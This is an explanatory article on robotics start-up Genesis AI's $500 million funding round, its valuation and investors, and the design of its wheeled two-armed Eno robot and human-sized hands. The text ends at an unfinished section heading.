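# Genesis AI's $500 million funding round and its Eno robot

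## Genesis AI, Eno and the problem they are meant to solve

On 17 November 2026 the robotics company Genesis AI announced that it had raised $500 million at a valuation of $3.5 billion, as Dina reported in *Genesis AI raises $500m at a $3.5bn valuation for its Eno robot* (2026). The money is mainly for building and deploying Eno, a wheeled robot with two arms and human-sized hands, and for training the AI model that controls it.

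Zhou Xian, the company's chief executive, completed a PhD in robotics at Carnegie Mellon University in 2024. His co-founder Théophile Gervet, the president, was previously a research scientist at Mistral AI, the French developer of language models, and at Skild AI, now a competitor, according to The Robot Report's *Genesis AI brings in $105M to build universal robotics foundation model* (2025).

Genesis AI grew out of Genesis, an open-source physics simulator that Zhou announced in December 2024. It computes how objects move and collide, so that researchers can test ideas on a virtual robot before they risk a real one. More than 20 research laboratories had worked on it. Zhou said it ran 10 to 80 times faster than existing tools, then conceded that the comparison covered only three fairly simple, static scenes, as Pratty and Leprince-Ringuet reported in *Ex-Mistral employee seeks $80m for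 stealth AI startup* (2025). The company's present simulator, Genesis World, is a rebuilt version of Genesis, as Genesis AI's *The Role of Simulation in Scalable Robotics, Genesis World 1.0* (2026) explains. The Next Web's *Genesis AI is in talks to raise about $500m* (2026) is therefore mistaken when it warns readers not to confuse the company with the open-source project.

Reports differ on when Genesis AI was founded. Marchandon and Lo Nostro, writing for Reuters in June 2026, gave early 2025, while Dina gives 2024. The best evidence is in Sifted's *Ex-Mistral employee closes $85m round for AI and robotics startup* (2025). Sifted's reporters saw the company's creation documents and put the launch in Paris towards the end of 2024. Gervet left Mistral only that December, so the dates are probably just a few weeks apart.

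They also disagree, with better reason, about the company's nationality. Its home page gives its legal name as Genesis AI SAS, and an SAS is a French form of company. Marchandon and Sterling (2026), in *French robot maker Genesis raises $500 million at $3.5 billion valuation*, call it French but note that it also has a headquarters in San Carlos, California. The Robot Report's *Genesis AI launches Eno general-purpose robot* (2026) places it in San Carlos and does not mention Paris. Genesis AI (2026) calls itself "global". About 60 people worked there in July 2026, up from 22 a year earlier, and they were split roughly evenly between Europe and the United States.

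The founders have also changed which region they put first. In May 2026 Gervet said the company was prioritising Europe for its talent and industrial customers (Dawn, 2026). In November Zhou told Reuters that the United States came first, with American suppliers, contract manufacturers and customers, and that a broader European expansion would come later. "Franco-American", the label Colinmaire used in *Genesis AI* (2026), fits the company best.

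The public history is short:

- 1 July 2025: the company came out of stealth with a $105 million seed round (a start-up's first substantial outside investment) and a plan for a general AI model for robots.
- 6 May 2026: it unveiled GENE-26.5, the first public version of that model, together with a robotic hand.
- 27 May 2026: it presented Genesis World 1.0, the rebuilt simulator.
- 16 June 2026: it showed Eno, its first robot.
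- 23 July 2026: Bloomberg reported that the company was in talks to raise about $500 million.
- 17 November 2026: the company announced the finished deal, a Series A, meaning the first large round after the seed.

### From a model for any robot to a robot of its own

Genesis AI had no robot to show when Zhou and Gervet presented the company in July 2025. It described its planned product as a "universal robotics foundation model" with a "horizontal" platform around it, meaning that customers in many industries could build on it (Genesis AI, 2025). Gervet wrote in a post that the models would "control any robot, for any task, anywhere" (quoted in Leprince-Ringuet, *Ex-Mistral employee raises $105m for AI and robotics startup*, 2025). The training data would come partly from real robots and partly from the simulator, which would generate synthetic experience in bulk.

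Ten months later, the plan looked different. Genesis AI's *GENE-26.5* (2026) argued that better model training alone will not get a robot to handle objects well, because a weakness in any one layer (sensors, motors, control software, data) limits all the others.

The argument for building hardware starts with a shortage of recordings of skilled handling. People at work are the richest source of them, but a person's finger movements do not carry over to a machine with a two-jawed gripper or a hand of different proportions, a mismatch roboticists call the embodiment gap. The usual solution is teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely while a computer records the robot's movements, so the data fit the machine from the start. Each hour of this data requires a dedicated operator and a prepared workspace, so the collections stay small. Genesis AI chose to change the robot's hand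 instead. If it has the size, joints and soft surface of a human hand, the movements of a worker wearing a sensor glove can drive it more or less directly.

A teleoperated recording includes the robot's own delays and inaccuracies, so a model trained on it learns under the conditions it will later run in. A recording of a human hand includes none of these, so the robot has to follow its commands very closely, or its movements won't match what the model learned. For this reason, Genesis AI ended up writing its own control software too.

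The simulator's role changed over the same period. Its makers had wanted it to produce training data, but by May 2026 the company was using it mainly to test models. The company had found that it could afford to collect real recordings at the scale it needed, and that simulated data still took a lot of work to make useful. With people as the main source of data, a human-like hand probably mattered more than under the 2025 plan.

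Genesis AI developed its hardware in stages. In May, GENE-26.5 ran on arms from an outside supplier, and the company said the model could also run other makers' robots. A month later, Genesis AI's *Meet Eno* (2026) presented body and model as one system, designed together. According to Marchandon and Sterling, by November the company was designing its own motors, gearboxes, hands and actuators (the units that drive the joints), and using Nvidia chips for computing. One purpose was to shorten the cycle of testing and redesign. Zhou has said that the company brought hardware and software together "from Day 1". The July 2025 announcement only partly supports this. In it, the company called itself "full-stack", but the layers it listed were simulation, generative modelling and data collection.

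The shift makes the company easier to judge in one respect, because a particular machine now either does a job or fails at it. But it also leaves less support for the original promise, because good results on hands built to match the training data are weak evidence of how GENE would perform on someone else's gripper.

### Why plugging in a cable is hard

SiliconANGLE's *Robotics lab Genesis AI launches with $105M* (2025) explains that most industrial robots do a single task or a series of simplified motions, often with software that cannot adapt when conditions change quickly. That is enough for much factory work. An engineer programs the arm's path once, the production line delivers every car door to the same spot at the same angle, and the arm repeats the path without needing vision. Much of the effort goes into keeping the surroundings identical.

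Where nobody can do that, people still do the work. Wire harnessing, the bundling and taping of cables, is a standard example, because a cable never lies the same way twice. Charly Mwangi, a partner at the investment firm Eclipse, put the ratio at rarely more than one robot to 30 people even in the most automated industries. (Eclipse has money in Genesis AI, and Mwangi gave no source for the figure.)

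In *Genesis AI Raises $500M to Rethink Robot Learning*, Voss (2026) gives the smaller example of plugging in a cable, which takes a person roughly two seconds. A robot has to locate the connector, grip it, line it up with the socket, detect resistance, adjust the angle and register the click.

Each of those steps can go wrong. The connector is somewhere new each time, so a stored position is useless. If the plug sits slightly crooked in the fingers, it reaches the socket crooked too. To line it up, the robot has to get three quantities of position and three of rotation right at once, while its fingers tend to block the camera's view. (Engineers call each independent way of moving a degree of freedom. A door hinge has one, and Genesis AI's hand has 20.) When the plug meets resistance, it may be a millimetre off, upside down, or correctly placed but in need of a firmer push. Each case needs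 a different response, and a firm push on a crooked plug bends the pins.

Roboticists call this kind of work manipulation. It includes grasping, turning, inserting, cutting and using tools. Genesis AI considers it the hardest unsolved problem in robotics, and supports this by comparing it with moving around. Software that steers a robot through a warehouse divides the world into obstacles and free space so that the robot can avoid touching anything. A walking robot does touch the ground, but the ground is stable, the stride repeats, and the robot can often recover from a bad step. In manipulation, the task itself is contact with unfamiliar objects whose shape, weight and friction the robot can only estimate. The comparison understates the difficulty of walking a little, since legged robots kept falling over for decades, but it is right about contact.

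Errors also accumulate. If a robot gets each of the six cable steps right 95% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes the whole task with probability 0.95⁶, or about 74%. For a job of 20 steps, the probability is 36%, and Genesis AI's cooking demonstration has more than 20. To finish a 20-step job 95% of the time, the robot would need to get each step right about 99.7% of the time. Real steps are not independent. A robot will do better than this estimate if it can retry failed steps, and worse if it carries a slightly bad grip through every later step.

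### What a robot foundation model is, and how engineers test one

A robot foundation model is a large neural network, trained on varied data, that is meant to control a robot across many tasks by reacting to its surroundings instead of following a programmed path. While the robot works, the network repeatedly takes in camera images, an instruction in words, the current positions of the joints and, in GENE's case, signals from touch sensors. From these it computes the next stretch of movement. The idea comes from language AI, where a single network trained on a large amount of text proved able to do jobs that had each needed a separate program. Roboticists hope that a model trained on enough kinds of gripping and inserting will need very little extra training to handle a new type of plug.

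The broad training comes first and is called pre-training. Engineers may then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small amount of data for one task, such as half an hour of recordings of one connector going into one socket. If the model can do the task without any recordings of it, its performance is called zero-shot. This matters a great deal in a factory that changes its products often, since each change could otherwise require another round of recording. Genesis AI's stated aim is "instant deployment", where each new task requires almost no work specific to it.

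To find out how close a model is to that, engineers count episodes, which are single attempts at a task from start to finish, in training data or in a test. The easy way to score a model is open-loop evaluation. Engineers feed it a recorded episode and, moment by moment, compare the movement it predicts with the movement in the recording. A wrong prediction doesn't affect the next image, which comes from the recording. In closed-loop evaluation, the model's output moves the plug, and the next image shows where the plug went. Small errors can compound only in the closed loop, so only a closed-loop test can show whether the cable ends up in the socket. Genesis AI considers open-loop scores insufficient for robotics.

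Closed-loop tests on real hardware are slow because a person has to watch a robot make one attempt at a time. The company has moved these tests into Genesis World, where a model can make thousands of attempts in simulation with nobody watching. However, a simulated robot never behaves exactly like a real one. The simulated lighting, friction or motor delay may be wrong, and roboticists call the resulting difference in behaviour the sim-to-real gap. For example, a simulated socket with slightly too little friction would make every model look better at plugging in cables than it is.

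## What the financing shows about the company

Investors can ask for test results that a company keeps from the public, so a large funding round may be a sign that the private evidence is good. But the price of a round also depends on its legal terms, what similar companies have recently raised and how much the investors can afford to lose. The amount and headline valuation of Genesis AI's round are public, but most of its terms haven't been disclosed.

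### Who invested, and for what

Three firms co-led the Series A: Khosla Ventures, an early backer of OpenAI; Eclipse, which invests in physical industries; and Premji Invest, which manages money for the Indian technology billionaire Azim Premji. The fullest list of the other investors is in EconoTimes' *Genesis AI Raises $500 Million to Expand Its Robot Business* (2026):

- **Funds:** Durable Capital Partners, accounts that T. Rowe Price Associates advises, HSG (formerly Sequoia China) and Bpifrance, the French state-backed investor.
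- **Companies:** Nvidia, AMD, Samsung and Ericsson, mostly through their venture arms, and Zoom.
- **Individuals:** former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, Zoom chief executive Eric Yuan, Yahoo co-founder Jerry Yang, the French telecoms entrepreneur Xavier Niel and former Tesla finance chief Zach Kirkhorn.

Six of the investors had already put money into the seed round: Khosla Ventures, Eclipse, Bpifrance, HSG, Schmidt and Niel. They have followed the company closely since 2025 and chose to buy more, which is a good sign. However, the paper value of their older shares rises with the price of the new ones, so they had less reason than a newcomer to bargain hard. Premji Invest, Durable Capital and T. Rowe Price were not among the investors that Genesis AI named in 2025, and their participation is better evidence that outsiders found the price acceptable.

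The deal closely matches the one that Bloomberg's sources described in July. The valuation under discussion then was $3 billion before the new money, as The Next Web recounted. Premji Invest was in talks to lead, while HSG and the venture firm Northzone were considering investing more. Premji ended up sharing the lead with two existing investors, and Northzone is not among the named participants. The price held for almost four months, so the investors apparently found nothing in due diligence bad enough to lower it, and competition among them didn't push it up.

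Genesis AI plans to spend the money on collecting more data, training larger models, improving how its robots handle objects, hiring researchers and engineers, and producing and deploying more Enos. It gave no amounts for these items, so the balance between research and production is unknown. Spending mostly on factories would show that the company believes its design is nearly finished, while spending mostly on data and training would show that it is still doing research.

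### What the $3.5 billion figure means

EconoTimes confirms that the $3.5 billion valuation is post-money, meaning it includes the $500 million raised. The pre-money valuation, the value investors put on the company before their money arrived, was therefore $3.0 billion, as in the July reports.

Suppose Genesis AI had 300 million shares before the round. At a pre-money valuation of $3.0 billion, each share is worth $10, so the investors' $500 million buys 50 million new shares and brings the total to 350 million. The new shares make up about 14.3% of the company, and the existing shares make up the other 85.7% or so. A founder who owned 20% before the round would own about 17.1% after it.

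One of two things that could change this is an option pool, a block of shares that a company sets aside to pay future employees. If Genesis AI created a new pool equal to 5% of the enlarged company, the buyers would still hold 14.3%, but the earlier holders would have 80.7%. The $3.0 billion would then include $175 million of shares that nobody owned yet.

Investors sometimes spend part of a round on buying existing shares from founders or employees, and that money never reaches the company. The Next Web reported in July that the split between new and existing shares was still undisclosed. If $100 million of the $500 million had gone to earlier holders, Genesis AI would have $400 million to spend, and the pre-money valuation would be $3.1 billion. The July reports gave $3 billion, which suggests that all or nearly all of the money went to the company, although that figure may have been rounded.

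### Why the company may be worth less than its headline valuation

Multiplying the newest share price by the number of shares gives a company's value only if all its shares are worth the same. This is usually true of companies on the stock market, but start-ups typically give founders and employees common shares and sell investors preferred shares, which carry extra rights. The newest preferred shares often carry the most rights.

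When someone buys a company, the standard extra right lets preferred investors either convert their shares into common shares and take their percentage of the price, or get their original investment back before the common shareholders receive anything. If the new investors in Genesis AI have this right, they would receive one-seventh of the sale price or $500 million, whichever is larger (or the whole price, if it is less than $500 million). In a $7 billion sale, they would convert and receive $1 billion. In a $1 billion sale, one-seventh would be only $143 million, so they would take back their $500 million, which is half the sale price.

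This protection has value from the day of the investment, and the investors pay for it in the share price. Applying that price to everyone's shares overstates what the company is worth. In *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) used the share terms in legal filings to calculate a value for each class of share in 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. The headline valuations were on average 48% above the calculated fair value, and 14 companies had headline valuations more than twice their fair value. At the calculated values, 65 of the 135 were worth less than $1 billion.

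In the working paper of the same title, Gornall and Strebulaev (2017) used the payments company Square as an example. In October 2014 Square sold preferred shares for $15.46 each. Multiplying that price by all 388 million shares gave the $6 billion that the financial press reported. But the new investors ranked ahead of all other shareholders, and Square had promised them at least a 20% gain if it went public. Gornall and Strebulaev took those rights into account and calculated a value of $2.2 billion. Thirteen months later Square went public at $9 a share, which valued it at $2.66 billion before counting the money raised in the offering. It had to give the 2014 investors another $93 million in shares.

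They also calculated the effect of each right separately. Their example is a company that has already raised $50 million and now raises $100 million at a post-money valuation of $1 billion. Even on standard terms, the company is worth $771 million, so the headline valuation is 30% too high. Each later row of the table changes one term.

| Right of the newest investors | How it works | Headline above fair value |
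|---|---|---|
| Standard terms | Money back or conversion in a sale; automatic conversion when the company goes public | 30% |
| Seniority | They collect before earlier investors do | 36% |
| Participation, without a cap | They take their money back and then a share of the rest as well | 53% |
| Veto over conversion | They can keep their preferred rights if the company goes public at a low price | 55% |
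| Break-even guarantee | They receive extra shares if the company goes public at a low price | 56% |
| Double money back | They can claim twice their investment in a sale | 94% |

None of these terms is public for Genesis AI. The size of the option pool is also unknown, which matters because the headline figure includes shares the company has not yet issued. In the example, the overstatement is 23% without a pool and 37% with a 10% pool.

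The headline valuation also overstates a company's real value by less when investors buy a larger share of it. In the example, a $400 million investment reduces the overstatement to 14%. Genesis AI's investors bought 14.3% of the company, slightly more than the 10% in the basic example, so standard terms would probably make the headline a little less than 30% too high. That would put the company's value at about $2.7 billion. With the 48% average for American unicorns, it would be about $2.4 billion. These figures are rough illustrations, because the average unicorn in the study had eight classes of shares and Genesis AI has been through just two large rounds.

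The correction also assumes that the investors paid a fair price for their shares. Gornall and Strebulaev used that price to calculate the value of everyone else's shares. If the investors were too hopeful about Eno, $2.4 billion is too high as well.

### How the round compares with others in robotics

When a company has little revenue, investors usually look at what others have paid for similar companies as well as at its accounts. In 2025 and 2026 they had plenty of examples. Some of these companies mainly develop the AI model, as Genesis AI first intended to do, while others build complete robots, as it does now.

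The figures below for Generalist AI, a model developer, come from Bloomberg's *Nvidia-Backed Robotics Firm Generalist AI Valued at $2 Billion* (2026), and those for the British robot maker Humanoid come from SiliconANGLE's *Humanoid raises $152M at $1.35B valuation to bring human-like robots into factories* (2026). Figure (2025), an American maker of humanoid robots, announced its own numbers. Its total is money that investors had committed, some of which they may not yet have paid. The Next Web gave the size of the round at Germany's Neura Robotics but no valuation. Marchandon and Sterling say only that it was above $1 billion.

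The two most valuable model developers are Physical Intelligence and Skild AI. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) gives valuations and revenue for both, but not the size of their last completed rounds. Bloomberg reported in *AI Robotics Lab in Talks to Nab $1 Billion* (2026) that Physical Intelligence was in talks in March to raise $1 billion. Paul Smalera, in a newsletter from the investment platform Augment, wrote that the two companies together raised nearly $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Subtracting the $1 billion from that total leaves a little under $1.5 billion for Skild AI.

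| Company | Date | Amount | Valuation | Known revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | September 2025 | Over $1 billion | $39 billion | Not known |
| Skild AI | January 2026 | Just under $1.5 billion (by subtraction) | $14 billion | Over $100 million a year, at the pace of September 2026 |
| Physical Intelligence | Early 2026 | About $1 billion (as discussed in March) | $11.5 billion | None |
| Physical Intelligence, in talks | October 2026 | At least $1 billion | About $20 billion | None |
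| Generalist AI | June 2026 | $400 million | $2 billion | Not known |
| Neura Robotics | By July 2026 | Up to $1.4 billion | Over $1 billion | Not known |
| Humanoid | July 2026 | $152 million | $1.35 billion | Not known |
| **Genesis AI** | November 2026 | $500 million | $3.5 billion | Not known |

Genesis AI's valuation is unremarkable among its peers. It is higher than Generalist AI's and Humanoid's, but a quarter of Skild AI's and less than a tenth of Figure's. The highest valuations may also be the most inflated. Figure's investors paid about $1 billion for less than 3% of the company, at a valuation of $39 billion. In Gornall and Strebulaev's example, a valuation can be overstated most when investors buy a very small share.

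Revenue explains little of the ranking. Skild AI is the only company in the table with a known revenue figure, which was reported by the company itself. The figure is a run rate, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year. Skild AI's January valuation is about 140 times that figure. At the same multiple, Genesis AI would need yearly revenue of $25 million to justify $3.5 billion. Yet Physical Intelligence, which had no revenue in October according to Bloomberg's sources, was negotiating a higher valuation than Skild AI's.

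Physical Intelligence's valuation also shows how fast the market has moved. Bloomberg's *Robotics Startup Physical Intelligence Valued at $5.6 Billion* (2025) appeared in November 2025, and eleven months later the company was discussing a valuation about three and a half times as high. It had improved its models in the meantime and opened them to outside developers, but it had not begun to earn money. A good part of the rise must therefore come from investors' expectations for the whole field, and Genesis AI raised its money in the same market.

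### The case for the price and the case against it

Supporters point first to the size of the market. In July 2025 Genesis AI estimated that physical labour contributes $30 trillion to $40 trillion to the world's yearly output and that more than 95% of this work remains unautomated, but it cited no source for either number. If the estimates are even roughly right, the company needs only a tiny share of the market. Revenue of $350 million a year, a tenth of the valuation, would be about 0.001% of $35 trillion.

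This argument supports every company in the table equally well, including any that will fail. The estimate also measures what labour produces, which is much more than customers would pay for robots. A factory owner who paid as much for a robot as for a worker would gain little from the switch. The 95% can also be read as a warning, because engineers have had decades to automate this work, and the tasks still left to people are largely the hardest to automate.

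The investors' second argument, about data, is more specific to Genesis AI. Eclipse's *bringing general purpose robots to life* pointed out that developers of language models could draw on more than a century of text and images, while no comparable store of data exists for physical work. Eclipse backed Genesis AI to build one. Kanu Gulati, a partner at Khosla Ventures, similarly argued that a company with its own data pipeline has an advantage. This is plausible, since a competitor can copy a published training method much more easily than a large private collection of recordings. But both firms were writing about the seed round, before Genesis AI changed its plans for data and hardware, so their public reasoning describes a somewhat different company from the one they financed in November.

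Sceptics point to the lack of customers. Smalera questioned whether investors in robot AI are still disciplined about valuations, given how few of these systems are in commercial use. Physical Intelligence has warned that "real-world robotic applications are not easy" and that construction, surgery and warehouse automation each require an entire company. It therefore supplies models and leaves the applications to others. Genesis AI is building both the model and the robot and handling deployment, with a small staff. If Physical Intelligence is right, $500 million may not cover much of that work.

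Skild AI's revenue is the best evidence against the sceptics' view because it shows that some customers already pay for robot AI, though not that they will pay for Eno.

Both sides can accept the price, however, because a venture investor does not need to believe that a company will probably succeed. Suppose that Genesis AI has a 7% chance of becoming worth $50 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing. Its expected value is then $3.5 billion, ignoring later dilution and the years of waiting. An investor with a large portfolio could reasonably invest at that valuation despite a 93% chance of losing the money. In a 2017 survey that Gornall and Strebulaev cite, 91% of venture investors themselves thought unicorns were overvalued.

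### Nvidia as supplier and shareholder

Nvidia sells Genesis AI the computing chips for its robots and has owned part of the company since November. How much it invested is not public. Suppose it invested $50 million, which would buy about 1.4% of the shares, and Genesis AI later spent $100 million of the round on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia would then have received twice its investment in sales, mostly from other investors' money, and would still have the shares. Even after paying to make the chips, Nvidia could profit if Eno failed.

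Nvidia's investment is therefore weaker evidence about Eno than the same sum from a fund that earns money only if the shares rise. Nvidia has also invested in Generalist AI and in Figure, which said in 2025 that it would use part of its round to build Nvidia computing infrastructure. Buying stakes in several rivals makes sense for a supplier that wants the whole field to grow, so these investments give little indication of which company Nvidia expects to win.

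Some of the other investors have also backed more than one robotics company. T. Rowe Price invested in Physical Intelligence, and Eric Yuan in Generalist AI.

Nvidia's stake in Genesis AI gives it a reason to help the company's engineers and keep chip deliveries coming, although neither company has described any such commitment. The risk is that Genesis AI will stay with Nvidia's chips when a competitor's would suit Eno better. AMD, which makes competing chips, invested in the same round, so Genesis AI at least has a second supplier with an interest in its success.

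This does not make the whole round circular, because three investment firms led it, not Nvidia or another chip maker.

### How many robots the company would have to sell

The only available price for Eno is $90,000, from Humanoid.Guide's *Eno*, an online robot catalogue page that is labelled "Not Verified" and describes the robot as a prototype. The real price could be very different, and Genesis AI might rent out its robots instead of selling them, but $90,000 gives a sense of scale.

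Genesis AI would have to sell about 5,600 robots at $90,000 each to reach $500 million in sales. To match Skild AI's yearly run rate of $100 million, it would have to sell about 1,100 a year. In November it had only a small number of robots in tests with customers.

Genesis AI would also have to pay for building, installing and servicing each robot. If that took three-quarters of the price, $22,500 would be left, and the company would have to sell about 22,000 Enos to earn back the $500 million.

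Whether customers would want that many depends on how much work they get for the money. Suppose an Eno lasts five years and works eight hours a day, 250 days a year. Over those 10,000 hours, the purchase price works out to $9 an hour, before electricity, repairs and supervision. This is far below a factory wage in the United States, the company's first market. But a robot that works at half a person's speed costs $18 for what a person does in an hour, and one that drops parts or needs frequent help costs even more. The speed and reliability of Eno's hands would therefore matter more to a buyer than a modest change in the list price.

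## How Eno is built and what its engineering measurements show

Eno has two arms mounted on a folding, wheeled tower. The three segments of its body, which Marchandon and Sterling compare to oversized playing cards, fold flat when the robot is idle and rise to roughly human height when it works. Folded, the robot takes up about as much space as a checked suitcase, according to Fast Company Middle East's *The anti-humanoid*.

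The panels set both height and reach. If each one is 50 cm long, the top of the tower is 150 cm above the base when all three are upright. If the lower two lean forward by 30 degrees, the top drops to about 137 cm and moves 50 cm forward. The robot can then work across a deep bench, but the weight of its arms moves towards the front edge of the base, which makes the robot easier to tip. The base can rotate, so Eno can turn from one bench to another on the spot.

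Each hand has a camera and touch sensors, according to Forbes, which had a private look at the prototype. (Humanoid.Guide's *Genesis AI unveils Eno, a headless humanoid with dexterous hands* summarises the Forbes article.) The hand camera helps with the cable problem because the robot can still see the plug when its fingers block the view from further back.

Genesis AI also plans an optional screen on the upper body to show what the robot is about to do. Zhou told Fast Company that speech alone "has very low information density". A person working beside Eno could step back before an arm swings round, if the display matches the robot's next movement. The company had not finished building a version with the screen when Forbes visited.

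Genesis AI gave no figures for height, payload or battery life in its launch announcement. The available numbers come from the press and from Humanoid.Guide's unverified catalogue entry.

| | Genesis AI | Press reports | Unverified catalogue entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height when raised | No figure | Roughly human height (Reuters) | 170 cm |
| Payload | No figure | 3 to 5 kg per arm (Forbes, prototype) | 12 kg |
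| Battery life | No figure | 4 to 6 hours (Forbes, prototype) | 8 hours |
| Weight | No figure | No figure | 120 kg |
| Degrees of freedom per hand | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The Forbes figures are the better guide, although the company was still working to improve both payload and battery life. The catalogue entry is inconsistent because it lists 40 degrees of freedom for the whole robot, but two hands with 20 each would account for all 40, leaving none for the arms or the tower.

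Each of Eno's arms can lift 3 to 5 kg, so the two together could lift 6 to 10 kg if they shared the load evenly. That is enough for wire harnesses, laboratory equipment and light boxes, but not for many of the heavier loads in a warehouse. The battery lasts 4 to 6 hours, so the robot would have to recharge or swap batteries during an eight-hour shift.

### Hands that yield when pushed

Genesis AI introduced its own hand, Genesis Hand 1.0, in May 2026 as the next step after the hardware GENE was using. It is the size of a human hand and has soft material over the palm and fingers. The company describes it as "back-drivable" and "direct-drive".

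A joint is back-drivable if a push from outside can turn it, and with it the motor. A car jack is not back-drivable, because the weight of the car doesn't turn the handle that lifts it. A higher gear ratio makes a joint harder to back-drive. A 100-to-1 gearbox multiplies the motor's turning force by 100, but to somebody pushing on the finger, it also makes the motor's friction feel 100 times as large and its resistance to acceleration 10,000 times as large (the square of the ratio). With a 10-to-1 gearbox, those factors are only 10 and 100.

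When a slightly crooked plug meets the rim of a socket, a back-drivable finger gives way a little so the plug can slide into line, whereas a stiff finger keeps pushing and may bend the pins. Giving way also makes it safer for a person to bump into the robot.

Strictly, direct drive means the motor turns the joint without gears, but robot-hand engineers often use the term more loosely. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026) groups direct drive with "quasi-direct" designs, in which each joint has its own small motor and gearbox inside the finger or palm. Genesis AI probably uses the term in this looser sense, since a motor thin enough for a finger is weak without gears.

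The main alternatives to putting a motor at each joint are tendons pulled by motors in the forearm and linkages that move several joints together. Tendons keep the hand light but stretch and slacken, so the same motor position can produce a different finger position from one month to the next. A motor at each joint keeps the relation between motor and finger simple, which helps both the control software and the learning model. The drawbacks are heat in a small space, modest finger force and the cost of 20 tiny motors per hand.

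Twenty degrees of freedom is normal for an advanced hand. Pei finds that leading designs are converging on 20 to 22. The electronics maker Xiaomi studied 1,827 factory procedures and reported that hands with 17 to 21 degrees of freedom achieved 15–38% more stable grasps than hands with 6 to 15, with diminishing returns above 23. Xiaomi sells a hand with 21 degrees of freedom, so it had a commercial interest in that result.

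### Why the hand copies human proportions

Suppose a worker pinches a small screw between thumb and index finger, and a robot copies the angle of every joint. If the worker's finger is 80 mm long and the robot's is 10% longer, the robot's fingertip can end up 8 mm out of place, and the screw falls.

Engineers correct for this with retargeting, software that converts human movements into commands for a differently shaped hand. The software might find joint angles that put the robot's fingertips in the right place, but then the middle of each finger is in the wrong place, which matters when the hand wraps around a tool handle. A hand with fewer joints may be unable to make the movement at all. If the robot's hand matches the human hand in lengths and joints, it can use the recorded angles almost unchanged. Genesis AI describes this as a "1:1:1 mapping" between its data glove, the worker's hand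 and the robot's.

The robot hand cannot exactly match every worker's hand, because hand sizes vary. One wearable recording device in Pei's survey fits hands from 140 to 217 mm long. If Genesis AI's hand were 185 mm long, the largest of these hands would be 17% longer, so some conversion would still be necessary. Pei also cites a systematic comparison of retargeting methods, which concluded that mechanical differences make it impossible to reproduce human motion fully. The company's phrase "near-lossless" is therefore too strong, but a close match should still remove much of the error.

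Some evidence suggests that resemblance to humans helps. Liber-0's developers trained two robots on the same glove recordings, and the one with a human-like wrist and human-like camera positions scored 28.3 points higher on average than a conventional arm. This is a company's own result, and it concerns the wrist and cameras more than the fingers. However, a review of 125 papers found no benefit from human-like design when a robot turns objects within its hand. These findings can both be right, because a human shape may be the best one for learning from people without being the best one for handling objects.

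### Wheels or legs, and whether a robot needs a head

Genesis AI modeled Eno's hands closely on human hands but did not copy most of the rest of the body. Zhou told Fast Company that many potential customers had asked for wheels because they use less energy. Wheels are also steadier, since legs have to keep adjusting to hold a robot upright. Industrial customers wanted a machine that could move through standard warehouse aisles and park out of the way between shifts, according to urdesignmag's *Genesis AI’s Eno Robot Rejects the Humanoid Playbook*. Wheels are also safer in a power failure, because a wheeled robot normally stays upright, while a two-legged one may fall on somebody.

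Zhou argues that Eno doesn't need a head because "the brain lives on the chip", so a head would mainly be a place to put cameras. The people who record training data for Genesis AI wear cameras on their heads, Dina notes, and a robot that sees the work from a different angle has to handle images unlike those it was trained on. Eno therefore probably needs a camera near the height of a worker's eyes, even if it has no head.

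The company also bases its argument on how people would feel about having the robot at home. Daniel Hundt, its head of design, asks whether someone would feel comfortable meeting it on the way to the bathroom at 2 a.m. Zhou said most people the company had spoken to did not want a very human-like robot at home. Those conversations are a reasonable guide to taste, but they are not a survey.

Figure, Boston Dynamics (Atlas) and Tesla (Optimus) build humanoid robots. Their premise, according to urdesignmag, is that a human shape is the fastest way into spaces built for humans. Popa (2026), in *Genesis AI bets wheels beat legs in the robot race*, calls this the industry's consensus. Stairs are the clearest argument for a human shape, because Eno can't change floors without a lift. Kerbs, loose cables and gravel can also stop small wheels, which matters because Genesis AI eventually wants to sell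 robots for outdoor work.

Legs can improve reach too. A person leaning over a pallet puts one foot beside it and shifts their weight back to balance. A wheeled base has to stop at the edge of the pallet, so the arms and tower must cover the remaining distance. Eno's folding panels partly solve this problem, within the limits of what the base can balance.

But legs add a second hard control problem. Fortune (2025) reported that Deepak Pathak, the chief executive of Skild AI, said people use vision to "continuously correct" themselves when they climb stairs, just as they do when they pick up a bottle. A company building a legged robot has to solve both problems, whereas Genesis AI can concentrate on the hands.

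The available figures don't clearly show the energy advantage. Neo, a two-legged household robot from 1X, runs for four hours on a charge, according to Merritt's *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (2026). Eno's four to six hours is only slightly better, although the two robots may have very different batteries and workloads.

Wheels are the sensible choice for Eno's first market, factories and laboratories with flat floors. They make less sense in homes, many of which have stairs. Zhou seems to accept this, since the founders considered building a legged robot first and he told Forbes that a legged version would come later.

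### From the model's output to the motor

GENE does not move a motor itself. Its output passes through several layers of software and electronics, and each can add delay or error:

1. The model computes the next stretch of movement as targets for the joints.
2. Control software turns these into a smooth series of positions and speeds.
3. A controller compares each target with the joint's actual position and calculates how hard the motor should push. Genesis AI's controller does this 500 times a second, or once every 2 milliseconds (ms).
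4. The motor's electronics adjust the current in its coils to produce that force. The usual method, field-oriented control, keeps the magnetic pull at the angle where it turns the motor most effectively.
5. The motor turns the joint, through gears if there are any, and sensors report the new position.

For the third step, the company uses an impedance controller, which makes the joint behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to its target. In its basic form, the calculation is

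torque = K × (target angle − actual angle) + D × (target speed − actual speed)

where torque is turning force, K is the stiffness of the imaginary spring and D is the strength of the damper. The same idea applies to the hand as a whole. If the spring has a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a socket stops the plug 2 mm short of its target, the arm pushes with 2 newtons, about the weight of a 200-gram object. If the target is 20 mm away, it pushes with 20 newtons.

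A stiffer spring follows the target more closely in free air but pushes harder when something is in the way, so engineers have to choose between accuracy and gentleness.

Genesis AI replaced its arm supplier's controller to shorten the arm's response delay, which is absent from human recordings. Engineers could add an artificial delay to the training data, but the arm's actual delay changes with speed, load, position and contact, so a fixed correction would often be wrong. The company's software runs on reserved processor cores under a version of Linux designed to complete urgent tasks on time, which should make the delay more consistent as well as shorter.

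### How closely the arm follows its commands

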